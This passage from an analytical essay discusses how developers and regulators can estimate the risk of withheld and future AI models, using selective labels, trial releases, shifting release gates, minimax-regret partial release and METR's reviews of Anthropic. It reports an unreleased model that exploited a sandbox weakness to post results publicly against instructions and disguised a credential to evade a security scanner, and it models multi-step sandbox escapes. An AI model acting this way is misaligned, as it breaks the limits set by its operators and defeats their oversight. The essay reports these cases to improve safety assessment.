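Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied how to balance the two when cases arrive one after another and only the accepted ones reveal their outcomes. If the cases cannot be told apart in advance, the best policy is to accept a case when its estimated chance of a good outcome meets a threshold, which becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. The policy is more lenient early on because each outcome then adds a lot of information.

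An invented example shows why. Let a release be worth 1 unit if the model causes no serious incident and −3 if it does. With an incident probability of *p*, the expected value is

(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 − 4*p*,

so a release breaks even when *p* is 25%. The developer is unsure about one class of borderline model. There is an even chance that 5% of them cause incidents and an even chance that 50% do, which gives an average of 27.5%. Releasing one is worth −0.10, so a developer considering only that model would withhold it.

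If the first model causes no incident, which has a 72.5% chance, Bayes' rule lowers the estimated risk for the next one to 20.5%, and each further release is worth about 0.18. If it does cause an incident, the estimate rises to 45.9% and the developer stops. With *n* more models of this class to come, trying the first one is worth at least

−0.10 + 0.725 × 0.18 × *n* = −0.10 + 0.13 × *n*.

Trying a borderline model has positive value even if only one more model is coming. With nine more, the value is 1.07. A developer that never tries a borderline model would lose this value without finding out.

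When cases fall into a limited number of recognisable groups, Wei's best policy treats each group separately. For a developer, that might mean one threshold for models that are borderline on hacking and another for models borderline on medical advice. But a lender can learn from thousands of applicants in each group, as in the credit trials where lenders accepted people they would normally refuse. A developer may see only a few borderline models a year, and by the time it has learned much about one group, it may be building a different kind of model.

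Wei's policy picks cases by their estimated prospects, not at random. A lottery also keeps staff from choosing the borderline models they privately trust most, which would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose that over several years a developer has 30 borderline candidates, releases 10 by lottery to limited groups, and sees serious incidents from 2. Each candidate had a one-in-three chance of release, so each released model counts for three, and the estimate is 6 dangerous models among the 30, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 56%. The estimate is rough even after several years and serious incidents from two models, and it covers only borderline models, not those that failed badly.

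The developer could use a second lottery to choose the users. If it gives the model to a random 1% of willing customers instead of to partners it trusts, the work of those chosen should resemble that of all willing customers, so most of the reweighting becomes unnecessary. However, this doesn't increase the number of models studied, and volunteers may still differ from people who decline.

### When a trial release would be too dangerous

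Limiting a trial to a small group reduces the number of people at risk, but also what the trial can detect. In a trial of 100,000 agent hours, a model that would cause 8 serious incidents per million hours has a 45% chance of causing none, while a model that would cause 1 per million has a 90% chance. A trial with no serious incidents therefore only halves the odds that the developer has the more dangerous model rather than the safer one.

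Longer trials run into an ethical limit. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate of *L* or more takes about 3/*L* hours without a harm. A model whose true rate is exactly *L* would cause, on average,

*L* × 3/*L* = 3

harms in a trial of that length, however small *L* is. Three wrongly deleted folders might be an acceptable price for the information, if the users had agreed to the risk and kept backups. Three attacks that each killed thousands of people would not be.

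Exploration also has no value when the harm is severe enough. If an incident in the earlier example caused a loss of 300 units instead of 3, a release would break even at an incident probability of about 0.33%. The developer would refuse the whole class of models even after learning that only 5% of them cause incidents, so a trial that could only distinguish 5% from 50% could not change the decision. Showing that the share was below 0.33% would take about 900 releases without an incident.

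Consent is another difficulty. A customer can agree to let an experimental agent work on their own files, but the people it might harm, such as the owner of a computer it breaks into or the victim of a fraud, haven't agreed to anything. The developer can end a customer's access within minutes, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that somebody has copied or model weights that somebody has stolen.

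A lottery is therefore defensible mainly when the possible harms are limited, reversible and confined to people who have accepted them, such as faulty code in a test project. The developer should set the trial's size and stopping rule beforehand, and someone with no stake in the launch should enforce that rule. A trial release is not defensible for a model withheld because it might help with a biological attack. The developer would have to rely instead on simulation, closely supervised internal use, and tests of the separate steps an attacker would need to complete.

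## Estimating the risk of systems not yet built

A developer can't simulate or trial a model that nobody has built, so any estimate of its risk has to come from other models. An analyst who starts from field data has to make two inferences. The first is from released models to withheld models of the same generation, which requires correcting for the release gate. The second is from this generation to the next, which requires extrapolation even if that correction is perfect.

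Suppose the invented developer somehow learned the outcomes for all six of its withheld models, and three of them were dangerous. It would know that the rate for its 20 candidates was 25%, against 14.3% in the field record. Next year it will review 20 more capable candidates, and suppose that 10 of those are dangerous. The field record is then too low by

50% − 14.3% = (25% − 14.3%) + (50% − 25%) = 10.7 points + 25 points.

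Bounds, selection models and comparisons between gates all deal with the 10.7 points. The 25 points depend on how the new models differ from the old ones, and could have been negative if safety training had improved faster than the models' ability to do harm.

### Stable relations and overlap

An analyst can reweight today's incident rates to match the next generation's expected use, as with rates from internal use. The features to match include a model's capability, safeguards and tasks, and how long it works without supervision. This works only if these features relate to harm in the same way in both generations and the old models covered the range of features the new ones will have. Statisticians call the second condition overlap.

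Suppose customers of today's models spend 80% of agent hours in sessions shorter than an hour, which cause 0.5 incidents per million hours, and 20% in sessions of one to eight hours, which cause 2. The overall rate is 0.8. The developer expects the next model to spend 50% of its hours in the short sessions, 30% in the longer ones and 20% in sessions of more than eight hours, which no current model can manage. If *q* is the rate in those very long sessions, the next model's rate is

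0.50 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × *q* = 0.85 + 0.20 × *q*.

The rate is 1.65 when *q* is 4 and 8.85 when *q* is 40. Without an assumption about how risk grows with session length, no amount of data on shorter sessions can show which rate is closer to the truth.

Overlap is not enough if the relation itself changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, expresses the problem for a system that makes predictions as

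P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_deploy(*x*, *y*),

where *y* is the correct answer for input *x*. The inputs may look exactly as they did before while the answers that go with them have changed. The same can happen when *y* is harm.

In 2026, OpenAI suspended an unreleased long-running model that often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In one internal test, the new model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the public submission. An analyst who had recorded the task, the permissions and the sandbox for the older models would have found a clean record and expected the same from the new one. The analyst would have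 had little reason to record persistence, the feature that mattered, before a model had enough of it to cause trouble.

The features can also change within a single product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which developers keep retraining and connecting to new tools. Evidence about last month's version may therefore describe a different system from the current one. Even a planned change can make a forecast less accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model in which forecasts of rare failures got worse in nine of ten runs when the prompts used for fitting were of a different type from those used in deployment.

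### Two curves through the same points

In another invented example, a developer has released five models, each one capability level above the last and all with the same exposure. The table gives the recorded incidents and two curves an analyst might fit to them.

| Capability level | Recorded incidents | Steady curve | Curve with a new failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
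| 3 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| 6 (not yet built) | | 40 | 140 |

Each curve misses one observation by one incident, so they fit equally well. The steady curve assumes that ordinary mistakes cause four more incidents with each level. The other adds sandbox escapes, which cause almost no incidents up to level 4, 2 at level 5 and 100 at level 6.

Steady progress can produce a fiftyfold jump in how often a failure happens, because a modest gain in skill compounds when the failure takes many steps. Suppose an escape takes ten steps in a row. A level 5 model that succeeds at each step half the time completes all ten in 0.1% of attempts. A level 6 model that succeeds at each step 74% of the time completes all ten in 4.9% of attempts, about 50 times as often.

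Reading the 37 reports would be a much quicker way to choose between the curves than collecting more of the same data. A count of 37 has a 95% interval of about 26 to 51 from chance alone, and telling 36 from 38 reliably would take roughly 35 times as much use. If two of the reports describe sandbox escapes and no earlier model escaped, a new kind of failure has begun, and the steady curve is no longer a safe basis for a forecast. The analyst still wouldn't know how fast escapes will grow, because one nonzero count isn't enough to determine a growth rate.

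### How soon a new model leaves the range

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Over a year, that gives growth by a factor of

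2^(12/3.6) = 10.

If the trend continues, the best models in November 2027 will handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Field data on today's models contain almost nothing about agents doing work that long.

Incidents also enter the record late. Those with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to be reported. If incidents with AI models took as long, the horizon would have almost tripled by the time one was reported.

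The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human experts, which might change the doubling time.

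Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An analyst who plots incidents against time horizon could see a bend caused by this uneven scale rather than by a change in risk. Most benchmarks are worse in this respect because their scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

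Overlap depends on what people do with a model, and that may change more slowly than its test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 18 months. If Naam is right, everyday use will move outside the range of past field data well after benchmark results do. It is more sensible to record how long customers let agents run, and with what permissions, than to infer this from a benchmark.

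The trend may also be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models and thought a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. The exercise was informal, but the ambiguity is the same as in the table of incidents.

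Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much. A record of models giving medical or legal advice may therefore stay relevant to new models for longer than a record of coding agents.

### How a changing gate distorts the trend

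To extrapolate, analysts usually start with the trend in field incidents, but that trend can stay flat while new candidates become more dangerous if developers make their release gates stricter. Suppose a developer reviews 100 candidates in each of three generations and, for simplicity, its gate never stops a safe one.

| Generation | Dangerous candidates | Dangerous candidates stopped | Models released | Dangerous share of released models |
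|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Second | 28 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Third | 46 | 40 | 60 | 10% |

The field record has not changed in three generations, even though the share of dangerous candidates has more than doubled, because the gate's catch rate rose from 53% to 87%. If the developer took the flat record as a sign that it could go back to its original gate, about 22 dangerous third-generation models would get through, and the dangerous share of released models would rise to 29%.

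Relaxing the gate can mislead in the opposite direction. If 28 of every 100 candidates are dangerous in each of two generations, and the gate stops 20 of those 28 in the first generation but only 10 in the second, the share of released models that are dangerous doubles from 10% (8 of 80) to 20% (18 of 90). Someone reading the incident reports would conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous, even though the share of dangerous candidates had stayed the same.

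A register would expose both illusions, because it would show the number of refusals rising from 10 to 20 to 40, or falling from 20 to 10. Giving every candidate the same fixed set of tests, which the developer never trains against, would be better still. The scores would show the trend among candidates whether or not the gate let them through, at least until the models became too capable for the tests or learned to recognise them.

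Companies may also change their gates for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them. The field record would then increasingly cover models weaker than the ones developers run internally, and it would overlap less with the next generation even if no safety rule had changed.

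### The case for iterative deployment

Many developers release a series of gradually stronger models partly to learn from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company does this, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly. On that view, the only way to practise for its arrival was to treat current systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Releasing a model lets developers see how people misuse it, gives society time to adapt, and guides research on new protections.

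More frequent releases make the steps between models smaller. At the current rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 between releases if a developer releases a new model every two months, and tenfold if it releases one a year. Smaller steps preserve more overlap between new and earlier models, and they make it less likely that the relation between features and harm will change unnoticed.

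The plan works only if developers learn from each model before they build the next. If a developer released a model every two months and incidents took almost six months to surface, it would have released two or three more models by the time it heard about a problem. Faster detection therefore matters as much to this argument as gradual release does.

OpenAI supports this with the example of its long-running model, whose faults came to light only in use. Staff found, for instance, that their models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training on that weakness kept the model within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also reports that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. The argument depends on this kind of transfer, though the evidence is the company's own account of its practice.

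### New abilities and new kinds of failure

The same episode supports the opposing argument, that new abilities bring failures that weaker systems could not have shown. The older models had no recorded sandbox escapes because they gave up. OpenAI also describes the model disguising a login credential so a security scanner would not recognise it. Controls that examined one action at a time did not work against a model whose steps each looked acceptable.

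Delaney and colleagues offer a way to judge which lessons from released models will last. They divide arguments for a model's safety into three kinds: the model lacks the means to cause harm, it lacks the opportunity, or it lacks the motive. Arguments from lack of means are the most likely to stop holding as models improve. Much of the reassurance in the record of weak models rests on their lack of means, so it is little reason for confidence in models that have the means. Evidence that access controls work can stay valid longer if the developer keeps attacking the controls to find weaknesses. Evidence about motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to obtain because models sometimes only appear aligned.

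As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, deployment simulation can also miss a rare danger that comes with a new ability, and extreme value forecasts have the same weakness.

OpenAI concedes part of this in its own statement, calling insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether past experience helps than about whether the first failure of a new kind will be small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. The sandbox escape met both conditions. Iteration would fail on the first condition with a model that could help to kill thousands of people, and on the second with a model that hid its failures.

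### Technologies that people feared and that proved safe

Some optimists reason from much older technology. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen cited fire as an invention whose dangers people had exaggerated, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun cited writing, the printing press and trains. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technology, and AI is a new technology, so people are probably overestimating its risks.

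This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which only the successes are counted. Each of these inventions is on the list because the fears about it proved exaggerated. People who warned that airships were a dangerous way to carry passengers, or that certain pesticides and food additives would harm people, were right, so those cases are left out. Suppose people had warned about 100 technologies and 40 had turned out to be seriously harmful. A list of only those 40 would give a rate of serious harm of 100%, and a list of only the other 60 would give a rate of zero, just as a perfect release gate produces a field record with no serious incidents.

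A fair estimate would need a sample of all the technologies that attracted serious warnings, chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out. Even that sample could not include a technology that had ended civilisation. These problems remove one reason for thinking AI is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous.

Defenders of the historical argument have a better version that doesn't need a list of harmless inventions. Fire and engines were dangerous at first, and people made them safe by correcting one failure after another. Engines set many vehicles alight before engineers added firewalls and fire suppression. Like the case for iterative deployment, this argument depends on people noticing each failure and still being able to correct it. A burning city meets that condition, but some of the harms that AI developers test for may not.

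### Forecasts made before release

Both sides could commit to predictions in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that some established risk standards already call for comparing predicted with actual outcomes. It also points out that some dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant history to predict from.

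A capability forecast should specify the test as well as the number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predictions she made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she judged that her forecast had been much too conservative. Yet the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole range of 15 to 40. By November the best figure was 27 hours, close to her median, but METR had measured it on new tasks, so whether she was too cautious depends partly on which tasks one counts.

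Before training each new model, a developer could register a forecast of the harm it might cause, using only data from earlier generations. OpenAI's simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 don't test this method, because the researchers already had the model to run. The forecast should give a range for each kind of incident and state the exposure and safeguards it assumes. The developer should also score its forecasts for models it withholds, wherever internal use or a trial provides an outcome.

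If the developer registers ten forecasts with 80% ranges and its method is sound, about eight outcomes should fall within their ranges. Assuming the forecasts are independent, five or fewer would do so only 3% of the time. The results would favour the proponents of iterative deployment if the ranges remained reliable across large jumps in capability. They would favour the critics if the misses grew with the size of the jump and the models mostly proved more dangerous than forecast.

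Good forecasts of familiar incidents would not settle the central disagreement. The developer should therefore also register the probability that the new model will show a serious kind of failure absent from the record, and how soon it expects monitoring to catch it. Experience with weaker systems would be helping as its proponents hope if such failures kept turning up in limited use while they were still mild, but not if they appeared only after wide release or were severe the first time.

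Testing a method on past generations is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it can mislead. In the example of the two curves, an analyst could hide the level 5 result and use each theory to predict it. The predictions would be 36 and 38, both close to the actual result of 37, so both theories would pass.

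## Reporting the estimate and deciding on it

Data on released models can fit a reassuring theory and an alarming one equally well, so a regulator will often have to decide using a range. An analyst who leads with the most precise number hides how much it depends on assumptions. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski (2025) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. The report should therefore present the bounds in order, from those based on the data alone to those that need the strongest assumption.

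### The order of the results

The table does this for the six withheld models in the invented year, supposing that every incident came to light.

| Step | Entry for the invented year |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of the six withheld models that would cause a serious incident in standard use, if released as they stand |
| Record and its gaps | 20 candidates, 14 released, 2 of those with incidents, no outcomes for the other six |
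| No assumptions | 0% to 100% |
| Withheld models at least as risky as released ones | 14.3% to 100% |
| Withheld models at most three times as risky | 14.3% to 42.9% |
| Single estimate | 33.3%, from a new test that flags two of the six |
| Breakdown value | The share is sure to be 25% or less only if the factor is at most 1.75 |

The target quantity comes first because it is easy to replace with another. Manski complains that researchers who cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters often estimate a different one precisely. A developer would be doing this if it needed to estimate the risk of an unreleased model but reported, to two decimal places, how often its released models misbehave.

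Giving each assumption its own row shows readers how much the result depends on it. Here the factor of three removes 57 of the 86 percentage points that monotonicity leaves, so it is the assumption most worth disputing. The single estimate comes late because it needs the strongest assumption, that the test's false alarms and misses cancel out across only six models. If the developer treats its 14 released models as a sample, it should also report each range with sampling error included. The range of 14.3% to 42.9% then becomes 1.8% to 100%.

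### Questions that expose a weak estimate

A regulator can reject many weak estimates without redoing any statistics.

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Which model, safeguards and users does the estimate cover? | Tests with the safeguards on support a claim about staff who work with them off |
| How many candidates did the developer stop, and why? | The report covers released models only |
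| How much use lies behind the incident count, and what share of incidents would come to light? | There is no exposure figure, or "no reports" has become "no incidents" |
| What is the range without assumptions? | The first number in the report is a single estimate |
| Did any released model score as badly as the withheld ones? | None did, and the report doesn't mention extrapolation |
| Do the developer's claims fit together? | It says that its gate stops 90% of dangerous models and that withheld models are at most three times as risky |
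| What would change the conclusion? | There is no breakdown value, or the developer set the safety limit after seeing the estimate |

An estimate that fails one of these questions may still be close to the truth, but it shouldn't count in favour of release.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The survey results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

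### Three ways to decide with a range

Suppose that releasing a withheld model brings 1 unit of benefit, that a serious incident does 4 units of harm, and that the probability *p* of an incident is between 14.3% and 42.9%. As in the lottery example, release is worth 1 − 4*p* on average, so it breaks even at 25%. The range includes probabilities above and below 25%, so release could be right or wrong. But if an incident did more than 7 units of harm, even a 14.3% risk would be too high, and if it did less than 2.3, even a 42.9% risk would be acceptable. In either case, a regulator could decide without a narrower range or a special rule.

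To maximize expected value, the regulator assigns a probability to each possible value of *p* and chooses the option with the best average result. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 28.6% and release is worth −0.14, so the regulator withholds the model. If the developer persuades the regulator that the average is 22%, release is worth 0.12 and the regulator allows it, even though the field data don't favor either average.

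**Worst case.** Under this rule, which economists call maximin, the regulator compares the worst result of each option. Release could be worth as little as −0.71 and withholding is worth 0, so the regulator again withholds. Because the rule takes no account of lost benefits, the regulator would also withhold a model whose risk lay between 1% and 26%, although release could gain 0.96 and lose only 0.04.

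Under the **minimax regret** rule, the regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option for the true value of *p*. Manski favours this rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, because an option with a small maximum regret does nearly as well as the best one whatever the value of *p*.

| Option | Value if *p* is 14.3% | Value if *p* is 42.9% | Largest regret |
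|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Release to everyone | 0.43 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Release to 37.5% of users | 0.16 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

Withholding the model is better than releasing it fully, because the loss from wrongly withholding it is at most 0.43, while the loss from wrongly releasing it could be 0.71. A partial release is better than either.

Minimax regret also has a weakness, because its answer depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which may be the values that people find least believable. A less controversial standard, admissibility, discards a rule only if some alternative improves on it across all the possibilities. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that when the data fix only a range, in the type of problem it studies, every rule is admissible, "no matter how exotic", so this standard does not narrow the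 choice. The regulator still has to pick a rule and defend it, preferably before seeing the range.

### Releasing to some of the users

The 37.5% comes from balancing the two possible mistakes. If the developer releases the model to a share *f* of users, and both the benefit and the expected harm shrink in proportion, the regret is 0.43 × (1 − *f*) when the risk is at its lowest and 0.71 × *f* when it is at its highest. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

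0.429 × (1 − *f*) = 0.714 × *f*, so *f* = 0.375.

Manski compares this to an investor who spreads their money across several assets, giving up the chance of the best result to avoid the worst. A regulator who maximises expected value would not diversify here. Manski shows elsewhere that such a planner generally treats everyone or no one when value rises in proportion to the number of people treated.

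The calculation fails when harm does not shrink along with the number of users. Suppose that a dangerous model would let any one of ten hostile users carry out an attack, and that a single attack causes the entire loss of 4 units. Releasing the model to a random 37.5% of users would give at least one of the ten access with probability

1 − 0.625¹⁰ = 99.1%.

Under a partial release, the public would bear almost all of the risk and get 37.5% of the benefit. With *p* at 42.9%, the partial release is worth −1.32, which is worse than releasing to everyone. (If there were only one hostile user, that person would have a 37.5% chance of getting access, and the original calculation would still hold.) The same problem arises if a thief could copy the model's weights, or if one agent could spread to other computers by itself. For these harms, the choice is between full release and none, unless the developer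 can identify the hostile users.

### Approving drugs in stages

Drug regulation offers a precedent, at least in theory. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) criticises the FDA's choice between approving a drug fully and refusing it. The agency may approve a drug that is worse than the existing treatment, a mistake that monitoring after approval sometimes corrects. It may also refuse a drug that is better, and this mistake is commonly permanent because use of the drug stops and no more data arrive. At a release gate, wrongly withholding an AI model is likewise harder to correct than wrongly releasing one.

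Manski argues that small samples are a minor source of error in drug trials compared with measuring the wrong thing, which even an infinitely large trial would do. The final phase usually takes about three years, which may be too short to observe heart attacks or deaths, so researchers measure cholesterol or blood pressure instead. The subjects are volunteers, some drop out, and, unlike in ordinary care, neither they nor their doctors know which treatment they are getting. Similarly, people deciding whether to release an AI model use its refusals in tests as a substitute for observing real attacks.

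Manski's (2007) remedy, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, is to let use of a drug grow with the evidence. In each period, the regulator would apply minimax regret to what it knows, so some patients would get the new drug and others the old one whenever the evidence hadn't settled which was better. In a more practical version, companies would run longer trials that measured the outcomes people care about, and could sell limited quantities in the meantime. The regulator would make a definitive decision once enough evidence had accumulated.

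The cap for the withheld model would start at 37.5% of users. If later evidence lowered the highest plausible risk from 42.9% to 30%, the cap would rise to 68%. If incidents instead raised the lowest plausible risk from 14.3% to 20%, the cap would fall to 22%. Once the whole range of plausible risk lay below 25%, the developer could release the model to everyone.

The proposal is for drugs that nobody yet knows to be helpful or harmful. This weakens an objection in a blog post by Healthcare Economist, that it is hard to justify limiting a drug that helps people and hard to see why anyone should sell a harmful one. The post's practical objections are stronger. Insurers might not pay for a drug until full approval, and much longer trials would make drug development even more expensive.

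Time is a worse problem for AI. The length of task that models can handle doubles every few months, so a three-year trial would outlast the model. A regulator would have to adjust the cap within weeks, using the same short-term measures that Manski wants to replace.

Regulators would also learn less from limited sales than from a randomised release, because buyers self-select. In slides on the National Academies website, Manski therefore calls partial approval a second-best approach and says the best way to learn would be to allocate the whole patient population at random. He leaves open how the scheme would affect innovation. AI developers might submit more borderline models if they expected at least a limited release.

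Restrictions can also do lasting damage, which is a reason not to refuse release whenever there is doubt. Chicago Booth's *A New Approach to Ensuring Drugs Are Safe* reports that the FDA issued a strict warning in 2007 about heart problems from the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, and use fell by 78% in 15 months. The agency removed the restrictions in 2013 after further studies, but sales never recovered. A later analysis of more than 320,000 diabetes patients found no link to heart problems. Researchers could discover this mistake because many people had taken the drug. If a company never releases a model, they have no comparable record of public use to study.

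### A developer that chooses its own assumptions

Minimax regret turns a range of possible risks into a precise recommendation, so whoever sets the range has a great deal of influence over the decision. The next table keeps the lowest risk at 14.3% and changes only the factor that limits how much riskier withheld models can be than released ones.

| Largest factor allowed | Highest risk | Share of users who get the model |
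|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 75% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 19% |
| 7 | 100% | 12.5% |

A developer that argued the factor down from three to two would double the number of users. It could do so in good faith, since nobody has measured the factor. But the same company usually designs the gate, keeps the record, decides what counts as an incident and profits from the release. Small choices in its own favour at each stage add up.

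A regulator can limit this by requiring the developer to register its target, assumptions and safety limit before the gate tests begin. It can also choose the factor itself, or ask for the decision under several factors. Finally, it can require the developer to use the same factor when describing how well its gate works. In the invented year, a factor of two means that the gate stopped only 46% of dangerous candidates, and the developer should have to report that figure. None of these measures would reveal missing incidents or candidates, which only someone with access to the company's files could find.

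### What METR's reviews of Anthropic added

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show what such access can achieve. They concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not an incident rate, but they raised the same problem of judging unreleased models from a record that the developer controls.

In its public Risk Report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

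In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have checked either conclusion.

Access also filled in some of the missing cases, because Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when they became available to most of its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump, with Mythos, and no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

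METR reported its result much as an analyst of withheld models should. According to Brinsa, the estimate of 1.9 had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how hard the test tasks were moved the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team members did not all agree, and they wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

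Readers cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help its competitors move faster. METR could at least state which findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa notes that METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An earlier review gave the company more power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions. A veto can still create its own selection problem. If companies blocked only the harshest reviews, the published ones would be unrepresentative, as released models are.

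The developer also decides who examines it and what they may see. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Ruberry (2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An evaluator also has some reason to stay on good terms with a company if it needs that company's permission to evaluate it again.

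Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can assess the evaluators themselves. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

Regulators and legislatures could see evidence that the public cannot, if companies agreed or the law required it. In November, a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not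 to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.
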